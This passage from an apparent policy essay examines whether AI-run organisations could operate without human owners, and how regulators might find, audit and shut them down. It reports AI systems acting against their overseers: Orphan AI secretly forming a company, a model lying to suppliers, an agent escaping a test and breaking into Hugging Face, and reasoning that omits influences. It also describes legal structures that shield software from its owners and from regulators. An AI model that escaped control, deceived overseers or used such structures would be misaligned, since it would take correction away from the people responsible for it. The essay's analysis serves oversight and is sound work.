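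Construction also needs skilled managers who can deal with surprises. If the ground is wetter than the survey suggested, 200 workers may be waiting for a decision. The day after Andon Market opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. A client who did that on a building site would quickly lose the contractor's confidence. This is a limit of Luna's abilities, and better agents may overcome it.

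The people who check a project have good reason to ask questions, because they have something to lose if it goes wrong, but they ask mainly about money, safety and legal responsibility. A contractor who is paid in advance may not care whether a person or an AI chose the colour of the roof. Andon Market's landlord accepted the founders' signatures, and the AI Luna then ran the shop. Similarly, a planning office that checks the applicant's name will approve an automated company whose human director signs whatever the software prepares.

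These requirements would therefore hold back an ownerless organisation much more than one with an inattentive owner. An ownerless organisation could try to hire a director, or pay a contractor to make the applications in the contractor's own name. The contractor would carry much of the risk and could reasonably ask who would pay if the client disappeared.

### Strikes, reports and resignations

Larger projects also involve more people who might notice something wrong. If each of *n* workers has an independent probability *p* of reporting a concern during a year, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance that everyone stays silent is 90% with ten workers and 13% with 200. Splitting the job so that each worker knows less might lower *p* to 0.1%, which would raise the chance that all 200 stay silent to 82%.

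Real workers talk to one another on site, so they do not form suspicions independently. One person's suspicion can spread, but workers may also reassure one another that everything is normal. A report achieves something only if an inspector, journalist or police officer takes it seriously, and workers who have seen nothing unlawful may have little to report except that they have never met the client.

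Even on a very large project, most of the people involved may not know its purpose. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, worked on enriching uranium without knowing that it was for a bomb. But a wartime government provided the land and money and could punish people for talking, and senior scientists and officers knew what the plant was for. An automated organisation would have no such legal power, though it might need fewer people who knew the whole plan.

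Workers can strike without knowing the organisation's plan. They may stop because of low pay or dangerous conditions, and the project stops too if the organisation can't replace them quickly. Skilled workers in short supply therefore have real power. People on RentAHuman have very little, because a hundred others may have applied for the same place and the workers have no way of knowing one another. A clerk at Andon Market is in between, because Luna can't serve customers in person but can find another clerk after a few short phone calls.

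People may also not want to strike. The carpenters in Critch's story, for instance, build houses that other people want and leave with generous severance pay. The ability to refuse work protects human control only if enough people see a reason to refuse before the organisation can operate without them.

### Robots instead of workers

One RentAHuman account offered $90 for someone to design the shell of a companion robot. The listing, which included the sentence "I need a body", attracted 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar think software probably wrote it, but they can't rule out a human author.

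Capable robots would mostly replace people who supply labour. Strikes would be less effective, and there would be fewer witnesses. If each worker has a 1% chance of reporting a concern, as assumed earlier, cutting the workforce from 200 to ten would raise the chance that nobody reports it from 13% to 90%. The organisation would still need planning permission, insurance and somewhere to put the robots. It would also still need public support, which robots can't supply, although people might support it for the cheap goods the robots make.

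Robots also depend on people, who manufacture and repair them, supply their parts and electricity, and often control their software updates. An organisation that replaces 200 workers with 50 rented robots depends instead on the rental firm, which may be able to stop all 50 at once. The firm's managers might see more of the work than any single labourer did, and a court could order them to act. But they would also have a financial reason not to act, since the firm could lose a large customer.

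The check would weaken much further if automated organisations could make and maintain their own robots, as they eventually do in Critch's story. They would need factories, spare parts and raw materials, and people would have to help build the first factories. Workers could therefore have the most power while the robots still depended on them, which may also be when the work pays best and seems least alarming.

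## Whether a company can run without human owners

Andon Market needed its founders to sign the lease. The argument's fourth premise is that an organisation could do without such people by becoming a company that no human owns. The company would be the tenant, employer and account holder, and software would make its decisions.

### What a company adds to software

American law treats a program as property, so it can't own a building, make a contract of its own or sue anyone. A company can do these things because it is a legal person. In this sense, a person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, whether or not it thinks or feels.

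LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, shows what a company adds through the example of a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in Bitcoin. The program could collect the ransom without a company, but it couldn't lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pretend to be a human, but that is fraud, and business partners would eventually expect to meet the person. With a company, it could lawfully send a different representative to every meeting.

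Founders also have their own reasons to register a company. Bayern (2023) explains in *Implied Organizations and Technological Governance* that American courts can treat people who do business together as a partnership even if they never registered or intended one. Partners are generally liable for the partnership's debts. Similarly, a federal court let a regulator sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, although the DAO had never registered as any kind of entity.

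### Bayern's company with no members

Most of the debate concerns the American limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, known as members, don't normally have to pay its debts. They govern it through an operating agreement, a private contract that lets them arrange the company's decision-making almost however they like. Many firms already use these agreements to leave some decisions to software. For example, an agreement might set the owners' pay by a formula so complicated that only a computer works it out, and a court would still enforce the result.

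Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, suggested in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a company with no members would suit software that earns and spends its own money. His *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) describes how to create such a company. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program determines, transfers the program and its hardware to the company, and leaves the company.

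Once the founder leaves, the program runs a zero-member company. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, but a court must be able to verify what it decided. The program also needs a way to hire a lawyer for the company, because a defendant who never responds to a lawsuit usually loses. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving. The state can still regulate the company, sue it or dissolve it, but nobody inside the company can overrule the program.

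### What happens after 90 days

The dispute is about whether the company survives the founder's departure. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, quotes two rules. Under the uniform act on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

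Bayern argues that the 90-day period is only a default. The uniform act lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and this one isn't among them. If he is right, a founder could use the operating agreement to extend the period from 90 days to 900 years.

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejects this reading. He argues that a company with no members is no longer an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". He also expects courts to refuse a result so far from what the legislature intended. Bayern replies that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that some states let people form companies with no members. Virginia sets no default deadline for such a company to gain its first member.

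Bayern has the stronger argument about the wording of the uniform act, but his examples support his case less than he suggests. A company formed without members usually lacks them only until a buyer is found, whereas the company he describes has deliberately lost its last owner. New York gives the last member's legal representative 180 days to agree to continue the company and bring in a new member. If an agreement allowed 900 years for this, a judge could reasonably doubt that the legislature intended to permit it.

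On the other hand, Vermont lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through a blockchain, and Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses operated entirely through code. These changes make it harder to dismiss control by software as absurd, though a company controlled by software can still have members.

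Even if Scherer is right, the company still exists on day 91. Dissolution starts a period of winding up, in which the company sells its assets, pays its debts and can still sue. This can take years, and people who are not members can carry it out. Bayern thinks an algorithm could too. But a court would be unlikely to accept that a company was winding up if it was still signing new leases five years later.

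Somebody also has to notice that the 90 days have passed. Operating agreements are private, and a member's departure usually leaves no public trace. If the sole owner died unnoticed, the software could keep paying the state's annual fee, and the company would look unchanged from outside. A zero-member company seems more likely to arise this way than through a founder following Bayern's instructions.

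### Owners who cannot interfere

A founder who doubts that the law allows a company without members can give it members who have no power. Bayern's simplest version uses two LLCs. The founder makes each company a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company then has an owner, but no human owns either.

In a more elaborate version, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to agree before they can change anything. Because 20 have promised to vote no, at most 980 can vote yes, and the program stays in charge. A court can dissolve a deadlocked company, but courts rarely do so, and the members could promise not to ask for it.

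A single friendly owner would be easier to find, but less reliable. The sole member of an LLC can normally rewrite its operating agreement, so they could dismiss the program and keep the money. Bayern's more complicated designs therefore protect the software from its owners as much as from the state. Someone willing to break the law could skip these arrangements and give a false name when registering the company.

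These alternatives make the dispute over the 90 days less important. A state that banned companies without members would still have to decide whether a company with 1,000 powerless members was any different. Bayern doubts that courts could make that distinction. They might manage it in a case this blatant, but it would be much harder with an ordinary owner who never looks at the business.

### LoPucki and the sale of company charters

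LoPucki largely accepts that software can control a company, and considers this extremely dangerous. He expects such companies to do best in crime, where having nobody for the police to arrest is a great advantage. Software also lacks the pity, or the worry about what friends will think, that may hold back a human criminal. It can copy itself into a new company much faster than a human manager can find and train a trustworthy partner.

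He gives the example of a company with copies in ten jurisdictions, each of which has a 90% chance of banning it. On average, one copy survives. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But governments influence one another, and a single scandal might lead all ten to ban the company.

Bayern argues that software, with the help of one willing human, can already do nearly everything that a company without human owners could. That is true of signing contracts and owning property, but the police can threaten that person with prison, and the person may get scared and back out. LoPucki is right that removing this person makes a criminal company harder to deter. It makes much less difference to a lawful shop, whose owner has little reason to fear the police.

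LoPucki also doubts that governments could close the gap. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it registered still governs its internal affairs. States sell these registrations, which brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. If Delaware insisted on human control, a founder could register in Nevada and still trade in Delaware. Existing companies can often move as well. Of the eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed, all except China and Japan let companies move both in and out, by merging, converting or selling their assets.

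This argument is stronger for secret ownership than for ownerless companies. Many customers want a company that hides its owner, so a state that requires owners to be named may lose much business. Hardly anyone has asked for a company with no owner at all, so a state could ban them and lose almost no business. The ban would still fail if one other state kept selling them, but no state would earn much by refusing to join.

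The federal government can also override the states. In 2018 LoPucki thought a federal bill requiring companies to disclose their owners had little chance of passing. But competition between states did not prevent such a law, and Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act less than three years later. The Act required many companies to tell the Treasury which people owned or controlled them. About four years after it passed, in March 2025, the Treasury removed most of its effect by exempting all companies formed in the United States.

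### Courts, filings and bank accounts

Sceptics expect an ownerless company to fail in practice when a judge examines it, when a form requires a human, or when a bank asks who owns it. Nobody seems to have tested how a judge would respond. Bayern's reply to Scherer cites no ruling on a memberless company run by software, so he and Scherer are both predicting what a court would do.

Bayern expects the question to reach a court only after the company has done a lot of business. He imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is hard to say what harm they have suffered, or why the seller should get the house back and keep the money. An unpaid creditor or a state that suspected fraud would be more likely to sue, and would have an obvious claim.

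Delaware's statute generally requires a corporation to have a board of human directors, but lets the founding document set a different arrangement. LoPucki tested this by registering BA 230 Corporation with a clause that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing and the company's annual report for 2016, which named no director, and in August 2017 it still listed the company as in good standing. The experiment suggests that the registry doesn't require a human director. But a human, LoPucki, did the paperwork, and the registry's acceptance doesn't settle how a court would read the statute.

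In experiments that LoPucki describes, the political scientist J.C. Sharman emailed 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries, and 17 were willing to set up a company without independent proof of his identity. He then had a Nevada corporation formed whose papers didn't mention him, and opened an online account for it at one of the five largest American banks. The bank accepted an unnotarised scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

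Sharman published these results in 2011. Since 2018, American banks have generally had to identify at least one individual who controls a corporate customer, so the same trick might well fail today. Even in the original test, Sharman was a real person with a real licence. A zero-member company has nobody it can truthfully name, so it would need someone to pose as its controller or would have to use a crypto wallet instead of a bank account. Having to name a controller is probably a bigger practical obstacle than the 90 days.

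### Orphan AI

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, asks who should own an AI that has escaped from its owner. In his main example, a firm called Parent, Inc. builds a program called Orphan AI to search patent records for inventions that could connect existing ones. Orphan AI drafts new patents and finds businesses that might pay for licences. Parent's employees file the patents because American law recognises only humans as inventors.

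Parent has also told Orphan AI to generate profit. Orphan AI finds several promising inventions that nobody has filed patents on. Without telling Parent, it sets up a company, Orphan, Inc., to sell medical diagnostic software based on them. The software makes a lot of money, and Orphan, Inc. keeps the profits.

Fagan thinks that under current law Orphan AI would probably fail to form the company. He notes that corporations need human directors, although LoPucki's experiment casts some doubt on this. He also says it is uncertain whether an LLC can last beyond 90 days without members. To continue the example, he assumes the law has changed.

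Fagan thinks Parent should then own Orphan, Inc. under the old doctrine of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to. For instance, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a riverbank owns the soil that the river gradually adds to it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a calf needs its mother, whereas Orphan, Inc. might run for years without Parent. Fagan relies more on an economic reason, which is that Parent would invest less in building such programs if it could lose everything they discovered.

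Ownership also determines whom an injured customer can sue. If the diagnostic software misses a tumour, Parent might say that it never knew the software existed. Fagan suggests that courts could hold Parent strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. Otherwise Parent could claim Orphan, Inc.'s profits while avoiding responsibility for the harm it caused.

### Unowned AI and its taxes

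Sometimes nobody can trace an AI to its maker. The maker may have lost track of it or hidden the connection. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan quotes, asks why anyone would own an AI and pay tax when they could program it to serve them, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free.

An untaxed service could also undercut its competitors. Suppose two services each charge $50 to prepare a tax return and spend $40 doing it. At the American corporate tax rate of 21%, the service that pays tax keeps $7.90 of its $10 profit. One that pays no tax can charge $47.90 and keep as much. Customers have no reason to avoid the cheaper, unowned service, so it may take over the market over time.

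Registering a company might not solve this. By default, the members of an American LLC, not the LLC itself, pay federal income tax on its profits. If an LLC has no members, it isn't obvious who should pay.

Fagan proposes assigning an owner to unowned AI. If the AI runs on a private server, the server's owner would own it. If it runs in the cloud, he would apply the rule that wild animals belong to whoever catches them, so the first person to decrypt the program and take control would own it. That person would then be responsible for its taxes and any harm it did. If catching an AI costs more than the AI is worth, as it might with one that commits fraud, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

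Fagan considers two simpler solutions and rejects both. The government could declare that it owns all unowned AI, but it would still have to catch the AI, and with no rivals it would have little reason to hurry. Alternatively, the law could make the AI a legal person that pays tax. He expects that such an AI could evade tax as a human can, in its case by creating hidden copies to earn money on its behalf.

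A serious weakness of the analogy with wild animals is that a program, unlike an elk, can run in many places at once. A bounty hunter who seizes one copy may leave a dozen others working, and could make more copies to collect more bounties. The hunter also needs the key to the AI's wallet to get its money. Breaking into someone else's server is currently a crime, so Fagan's plan would need an exception to the hacking laws. Thieves would presumably try to use that exception by claiming that the AI they had stolen looked unowned.

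### State laws against AI personhood

In the US, Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so legislators were probably thinking about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as well as about AI. North Dakota excluded AI from the legal definition of "person" in 2023, and Tennessee did so more recently.

These laws mostly don't cover Bayern's method. A founder who uses it never asks a state to recognise the program as a person, because the company is the legal person and the program only determines what the company does. A judge who disliked the arrangement might rule that it amounts to personhood for the program, but a simple ban on AI personhood doesn't clearly require that ruling. Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that give DAOs a legal form, so they evidently don't object to every organisation that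 relies on code to govern itself.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by barring an AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, or in any similar role, and voiding any such appointment. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) explains that an AI also could not own or control property. The bill would attribute any assets associated with an AI to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. If different firms built the model, launched the agent and ran it, they might all claim the business if it were profitable, but none would want it if it had large debts.

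Ohio hasn't enacted the bill. A member of the House introduced it in September 2025, and in late November 2026 it was still in a House committee, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's term ends on 31 December.

If the Ohio bill did pass, a founder could try to get around the ban on appointments by giving the program no title and writing an operating agreement that binds the company to follow the program's output. An Ohio court might well decide that this was a "similar role". But the founder could avoid the question by registering in another state, whose law would govern how the company makes its decisions.

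A founder could also appoint a human director who signs everything without reading it, since the bill would not require the director to understand a decision. By itself, the ban on AI directors would therefore stop few companies from being fully automated, and would mainly ensure that a human signed for each one.

The bill's liability rules could change more. An owner who failed to oversee an AI that could foreseeably hurt people or damage property could be liable for the harm. The bill defines "owner" to include anyone who deploys the system or has authority over it. A director who might have to pay $500,000 has a good reason to read what the software prepares. Registering in another state would offer less protection from these rules, because the state where an injury happens can often apply its own law.

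But some directors don't have $500,000. A founder could pay someone with no savings to sign, and put very little money in the company. Ohio's bill would address part of this problem by letting a victim sue a parent company or key stakeholder, but the victim would have to prove that it deliberately left the subsidiary too poor to pay damages. If the founder has disappeared and the company has no parent, the person who signed may be the only one left to sue.

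## Why such an organisation is hard to oversee

To oversee an organisation, the authorities need to know that it exists, know who answers for it, understand what it is doing, and learn all this in time to act. Automation weakens some of these abilities more than others. A registered firm with a known owner stays easy to find when software takes over, but it may start to act faster than anyone can follow. The authorities may also have the name of a company's director but still know very little about the company, if the director signs whatever the software prepares.

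An online lender is a good test case because software can do most of the work and governments already supervise lending closely. Suppose a lender's software approves 2,000 small loans a day, sets the interest rates and chases late payers, without anyone reviewing its decisions.

### Finding out that software is in charge

If the lender has a licence, the regulator knows that it exists but may not know that software runs it. The public register doesn't change when an owner stops reading loan files. Customers may not notice either, since they fill in a web form and get an answer, just as they would if people made the decision. Labels help little when nobody checks them, as the posters labelled "human" on RentAHuman showed.

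Unlicensed lenders are hard to find with or without AI. Regulators often learn about them from complaints, and a small lender attracts few. Automation makes them harder to find, because a program can open 50 websites under 50 names without hiring anyone. If each site makes 40 loans a day, the whole business is as large as the licensed lender's. A regulator who finds one site has found only 2% of the business.

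### Three assumptions about decision-makers

Benedict argues that most regulators rely on three assumptions: that they can identify the people responsible for decisions, that they can hold those people to account and make them obey the law, and that enforcement happens within defined jurisdictions. He thinks self-running organisations challenge all three.

The assumptions mostly hold for the licensed lender. The regulator can write to the director, fine the company and withdraw its licence. But the director it can punish did not make the lending decisions, and may not know why the software refused one applicant and charged another 30% interest. A large enough fine may still persuade the director to examine the software or replace it with something simpler.

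Suppose a lender is a set of smart contracts with an anonymous founder. A regulator would have no director to write to. If token holders vote on the interest formula, a court might hold them responsible, as the Ooki DAO case suggests, but if nobody votes, the regulator would have no one to question or compel.

Such an organisation has no single office where a national regulator can inspect the whole business. Its contracts may run on thousands of computers around the world. But the borrowers, the people who host the website and the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars are all based somewhere, and a regulator can give orders to those within its territory. Benedict therefore goes too far in calling jurisdiction "largely irrelevant" to these organisations.

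Benedict also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is a partner at PwC Australia, and *Humans at the Helm* (Benedict, 2025), which repeats the argument on the firm's website, promotes PwC's own software for running agents. The argument may still be right, but he does not distinguish between anonymous and licensed lenders, which makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

### Which AI did it?

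Even a regulator who finds the lender may struggle to identify which AI did something wrong. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man asks Claude to fix his slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and works with a group of small Qwen models, which examine his router and nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen models no longer exist, and the AI that approved the connection identified itself as a version of Claude that nobody will claim.

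Arbel and colleagues separate two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means connecting an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity means working out which AIs form a single agent with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because an owner can take reasonable care and still fail to predict what an agent will do. When a shop worker attacks someone, the law can punish the worker as well as any employer who was at fault.

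One explanation of thick identity uses identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never change Betty's behaviour. If the twins share a goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, the law has to punish both.

It is hard to tell whether AI agents should be counted as one or as several. Agents can copy themselves, work with models from other companies, and disappear when a task ends. An agent can also change gradually as its owner replaces the model, instructions and stored memories, until nothing of the original remains.

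Suppose one of the lender's debt-collecting agents threatens a borrower with prison. By the time she complains, that copy of the agent has shut down. A regulator who wants compensation for her only needs to know that it worked for the lender. But to prevent more threats, somebody must find out whether this one came from the copy's instructions, the underlying model or the agent that coordinates the others. Deleting one copy won't stop the threats if 30 others have the same instructions.

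### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It would have the usual legal powers of a company, but its ownership would be on record.

The owner of an A-corp gives a managing AI a secret digital key, which it uses to sign the company's actions. The manager can issue more limited keys to other AIs, such as a key to read loan applications without lending, or a key to lend up to $500. A public registry holds the information needed to check each signature, so when an agent offers a loan, the borrower's bank can confirm within a fraction of a second which A-corp the agent represents and whether it has permission. Every properly signed action counts as the A-corp's own, so the company can't escape liability by blaming a rogue copy, and nobody has to decide how many AIs were involved.

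For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on financial incentives. An AI needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp owns the resources that pay for it. If a court can take those resources, the managing AI has a reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their money and go out of business. Over time, they argue, the surviving A-corps will each behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

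The argument about money is incomplete, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 considers a scheme that would earn $20,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $1 million in damage. If the company had to pay in full, the expected cost would be $100,000, far more than the scheme would earn. With only $50,000 to lose, its expected cost is about $5,000, so the scheme is worth the risk to the company. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, but would let courts pursue owners who put too little money into the company, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

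Competition also removes companies for losing money, not for behaving badly. The lies that Claude Opus 5.5 told its suppliers in the vending simulation would have helped an A-corp survive, unless somebody caught it lying. And a signature can stop an agent from lending more than $500, but not from writing a threatening letter.

Arbel and colleagues accept that a voluntary scheme would not be enough. Some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require agents to act through A-corps, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials. Every A-corp needs a human owner, so this would rule out the zero-member company, but the owner might still never look at the business. A fully automated lender could therefore be a lawful A-corp. A cheated borrower could trace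 and sue it more easily, which is most of what the borrower needs.

### What the records leave out

When a lender uses a public blockchain, anyone can see every payment, but the record doesn't show who controls the addresses or what the payment was for. An entry might show that one address sent another 500 stablecoins at 14:02, and that payment could be a loan, a salary or a bribe.

In August 2016 a thief took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Anyone could follow the coins on the public record, but investigators took more than five years to connect addresses to people, which made the record valuable evidence. American authorities arrested the couple behind the laundering in February 2022, after finding the keys in an online storage account.

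Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current systems can establish that an agent exists and was technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise it.

The lender's logs may contain an explanation for each decision, but the software wrote it. An auditor can check some of what an agent writes against other records. For example, when Andon Labs' Vendo recorded purchases it had not made, a bank statement would have exposed the mistake. But an auditor can't use a bank statement to check an agent's stated reason for refusing a loan.

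Researchers at Anthropic tested models' explanations of their answers in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The model is now old, and newer ones may mention hints more often, but the experiment shows that a model can write pages of reasoning and still omit something that influenced its answer. Examining a model's internals cannot yet replace these explanations. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone with access can look at the billions of numbers inside a model, but people understand little of what they mean. Observers mostly have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour, and two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

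### Learning about it in time

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Knight had a known owner, a regulator and plenty of records, but none of these led anyone to intervene in time to prevent the loss.

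Lending is slower, but delay still matters. If a regulator takes 30 days to investigate a complaint, the lender can make another 60,000 loans on the same terms. It can also change its software during the investigation, so that the regulator examines a system the lender no longer uses.

Investigators may lose much of that time finding out whose agent they are dealing with. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is usually split between the victim and the company whose model the agent used. The victim sees what the agent did but doesn't know which company's model it used. That company has logs connected to a customer's account but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. In 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Hugging Face contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed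 something odd in its test. They identified the source only when the two investigations met. Identifying the source gave California a company to sue, and the state later cited the incident in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Blycha and colleagues.

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to connect the two halves. An investigator could pose as a borrower and include an unusual reference number, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in a message to the lender's agent. The agent passes the message to its model, and the company that hosts the model searches its logs from those few minutes for the number. An operator might filter out strange codes, so the investigator can instead use an unusual combination of subject and tone. The agent needs to understand this combination in order to reply, so removing it would spoil the agent's work.

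In tests, detection was near-perfect when the operator did not try to hide, and the subtler signals held up against attempts to disguise them. But the method works only if the host keeps logs and cooperates, and it doesn't cover a lender that runs a model on its own computers. The account may also be in a false name.

Chocron and colleagues think existing methods are good enough for individual cases, but that there are too many cases. They compare this problem with software security, where reports of new flaws rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The American agency that analyses these reports processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but its backlog still grew.

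### Agent codes, registers and customer checks

Estonia is trying to make agents identifiable before anything goes wrong. In June 2026 its government announced a plan that, as Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation*, extends to agents the country's existing system for letting one person act for another. A person could register an "agent code", and the authorities could look up on whose behalf an agent was acting. The plan gives agents no rights or legal personhood, according to Ilves, although some newspapers described it as giving legal rights to bots.

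The first version of Estonia's AI agent registration bill would have let companies register agents too, and let each person have several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government narrowed it to one agent per individual. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It argued that a code alone doesn't make an agent secure, and that agents also need to prove their identity and sign documents as reliably as people do with an ID card. Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November.

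The code would help a bank distinguish a customer from the customer's software. It would not identify the automated lender, because companies can't register agents at first, and an operator with something to hide is unlikely to register one anyway.

US Senator Mark Warner has published a draft bill for a federal registry of trusted agents, CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports. The Federal Trade Commission would set security and identity standards and accredit independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents, according to *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Each agent would be linked to its human operator's identity, and users could withdraw its permissions. Online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let people use at least one approved provider. The bill would mostly protect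 people who send agents to shop for them, and it would not stop a lender with an approved agent from offering loans on terrible terms.

Even a good identifier proves less for software than for people. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent has no fingerprint or other physical feature to check. It usually proves its identity with a secret key instead, and anyone who steals the key can pose as the agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent's identifier to a verified person on a blockchain without revealing who that person is. A borrower would learn that a real person owned the lender's agent, but an investigator would still need a way to find out which person.

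Banks have had to check their customers' identities for decades, and The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026) predicts that everyone will have to do the same with agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends that a business check three things whenever an agent asks for something important: who runs the agent, whether its owner allowed this exact action, and whether the action is within the business's own limits. He includes those limits because some agents work through their owner's browser and look just like the owner. A spending cap or a request for confirmation works even if the business can't tell the two apart.

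Such checks would be most useful at the lender's own bank, which could refuse to open an account until somebody took responsibility for the agent. They would miss a human director who opens the account and then lets software use it. A lender that keeps its money in its own crypto wallet would avoid the bank's checks.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

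California's law could cover a lending bot that pretended to be a woman called Sarah. It probably wouldn't cover Luna, the manager of Andon Market, when it didn't disclose in a job advertisement that it was an AI, because a job offer is neither a sale nor an election.

Disclosure also applies to whoever talks to the customer, who may not be the one making the decisions. If the lender hired people to read the software's answers over the phone, borrowers might never learn that software had set their interest rate. A regulator interested in handover would instead need to require companies to report which kinds of decision they make without human approval. The lender could do this in a few lines, and a false report would give the regulator a definite offence to prosecute.

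### Supervisors with their own agents

Benedict suggests that regulators could use AI agents to monitor automated organisations and raise an alarm when one departs from accepted norms. He would also require any such organisation that holds assets or trades to keep records that the public can audit. Stock exchanges have long done something similar to the monitoring he proposes, using simpler software to look for suspicious trading.

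A monitoring agent is the only one of these remedies that works as fast as the lender. It could compare all 2,000 loans each day and detect by evening that people from one district were paying more. However, it could check only the data it received, so it would miss unregistered lenders and anything a registered lender left out.

False alarms would also limit monitoring. Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 firms, of which 100 are breaking the rules. If the monitor catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises 1,089 alarms, and only about 8% of them are justified. People would have to investigate the 999 false alarms too. If the regulator instead let software decide which alarms to ignore, it would start handing over control itself.

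### The case that software is easier to audit

Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are "not inherently more anonymous than humans", because they use many of the same accounts, networks and communication systems. Inside a firm, software may leave much better evidence than people do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording every agent's actions, its messages to other agents and its intermediate results, and giving each copy its own identifier. Investigators could then reconstruct a failure step by step.

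Few human lenders could provide anything comparable. A loan officer may turn down an applicant after a five-minute conversation and write "insufficient income" on the form. Months later she may not remember him, and if she disliked his accent, she has good reason not to mention it.

An auditor can also run experiments on software. To test whether the lender discriminates by district, the auditor could resubmit 1,000 past applications with only the address changed. If many decisions changed, that would be strong evidence of discrimination, whatever reasons the software gave. This test would not work on a human loan officer, who would notice the repeated applications after two or three forms.

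These advantages exist only if the regulator can identify the operator and order it to hand over the logs and the software. The lender must also have kept the version of the software that made the decisions, and ideally somebody else stores the logs so that the lender can't edit them. Under these conditions, an automated lender is probably easier to audit than a human one, though not necessarily easier to correct in time. An anonymous lender may keep equally detailed logs, but the regulator can't order an unknown operator to hand them over.

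Software can also behave differently during an inspection. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The discrepancy came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads. Similarly, a financial regulator could test a lender's software by applying for loans under ordinary names, so that the software could not easily tell an inspector from a customer.

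## Why such an organisation is hard to shut down

Suppose a regulator has found an automated lender, tested its software and decided to shut the lender down. The lender needs an AI model, computers to run it on, money, and people who work for it or borrow from it. It may also use smart contracts and a registered company. Removing one of these shuts the lender down only if it can't operate without it and can't find a replacement before its reserves run out.

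### The AI model

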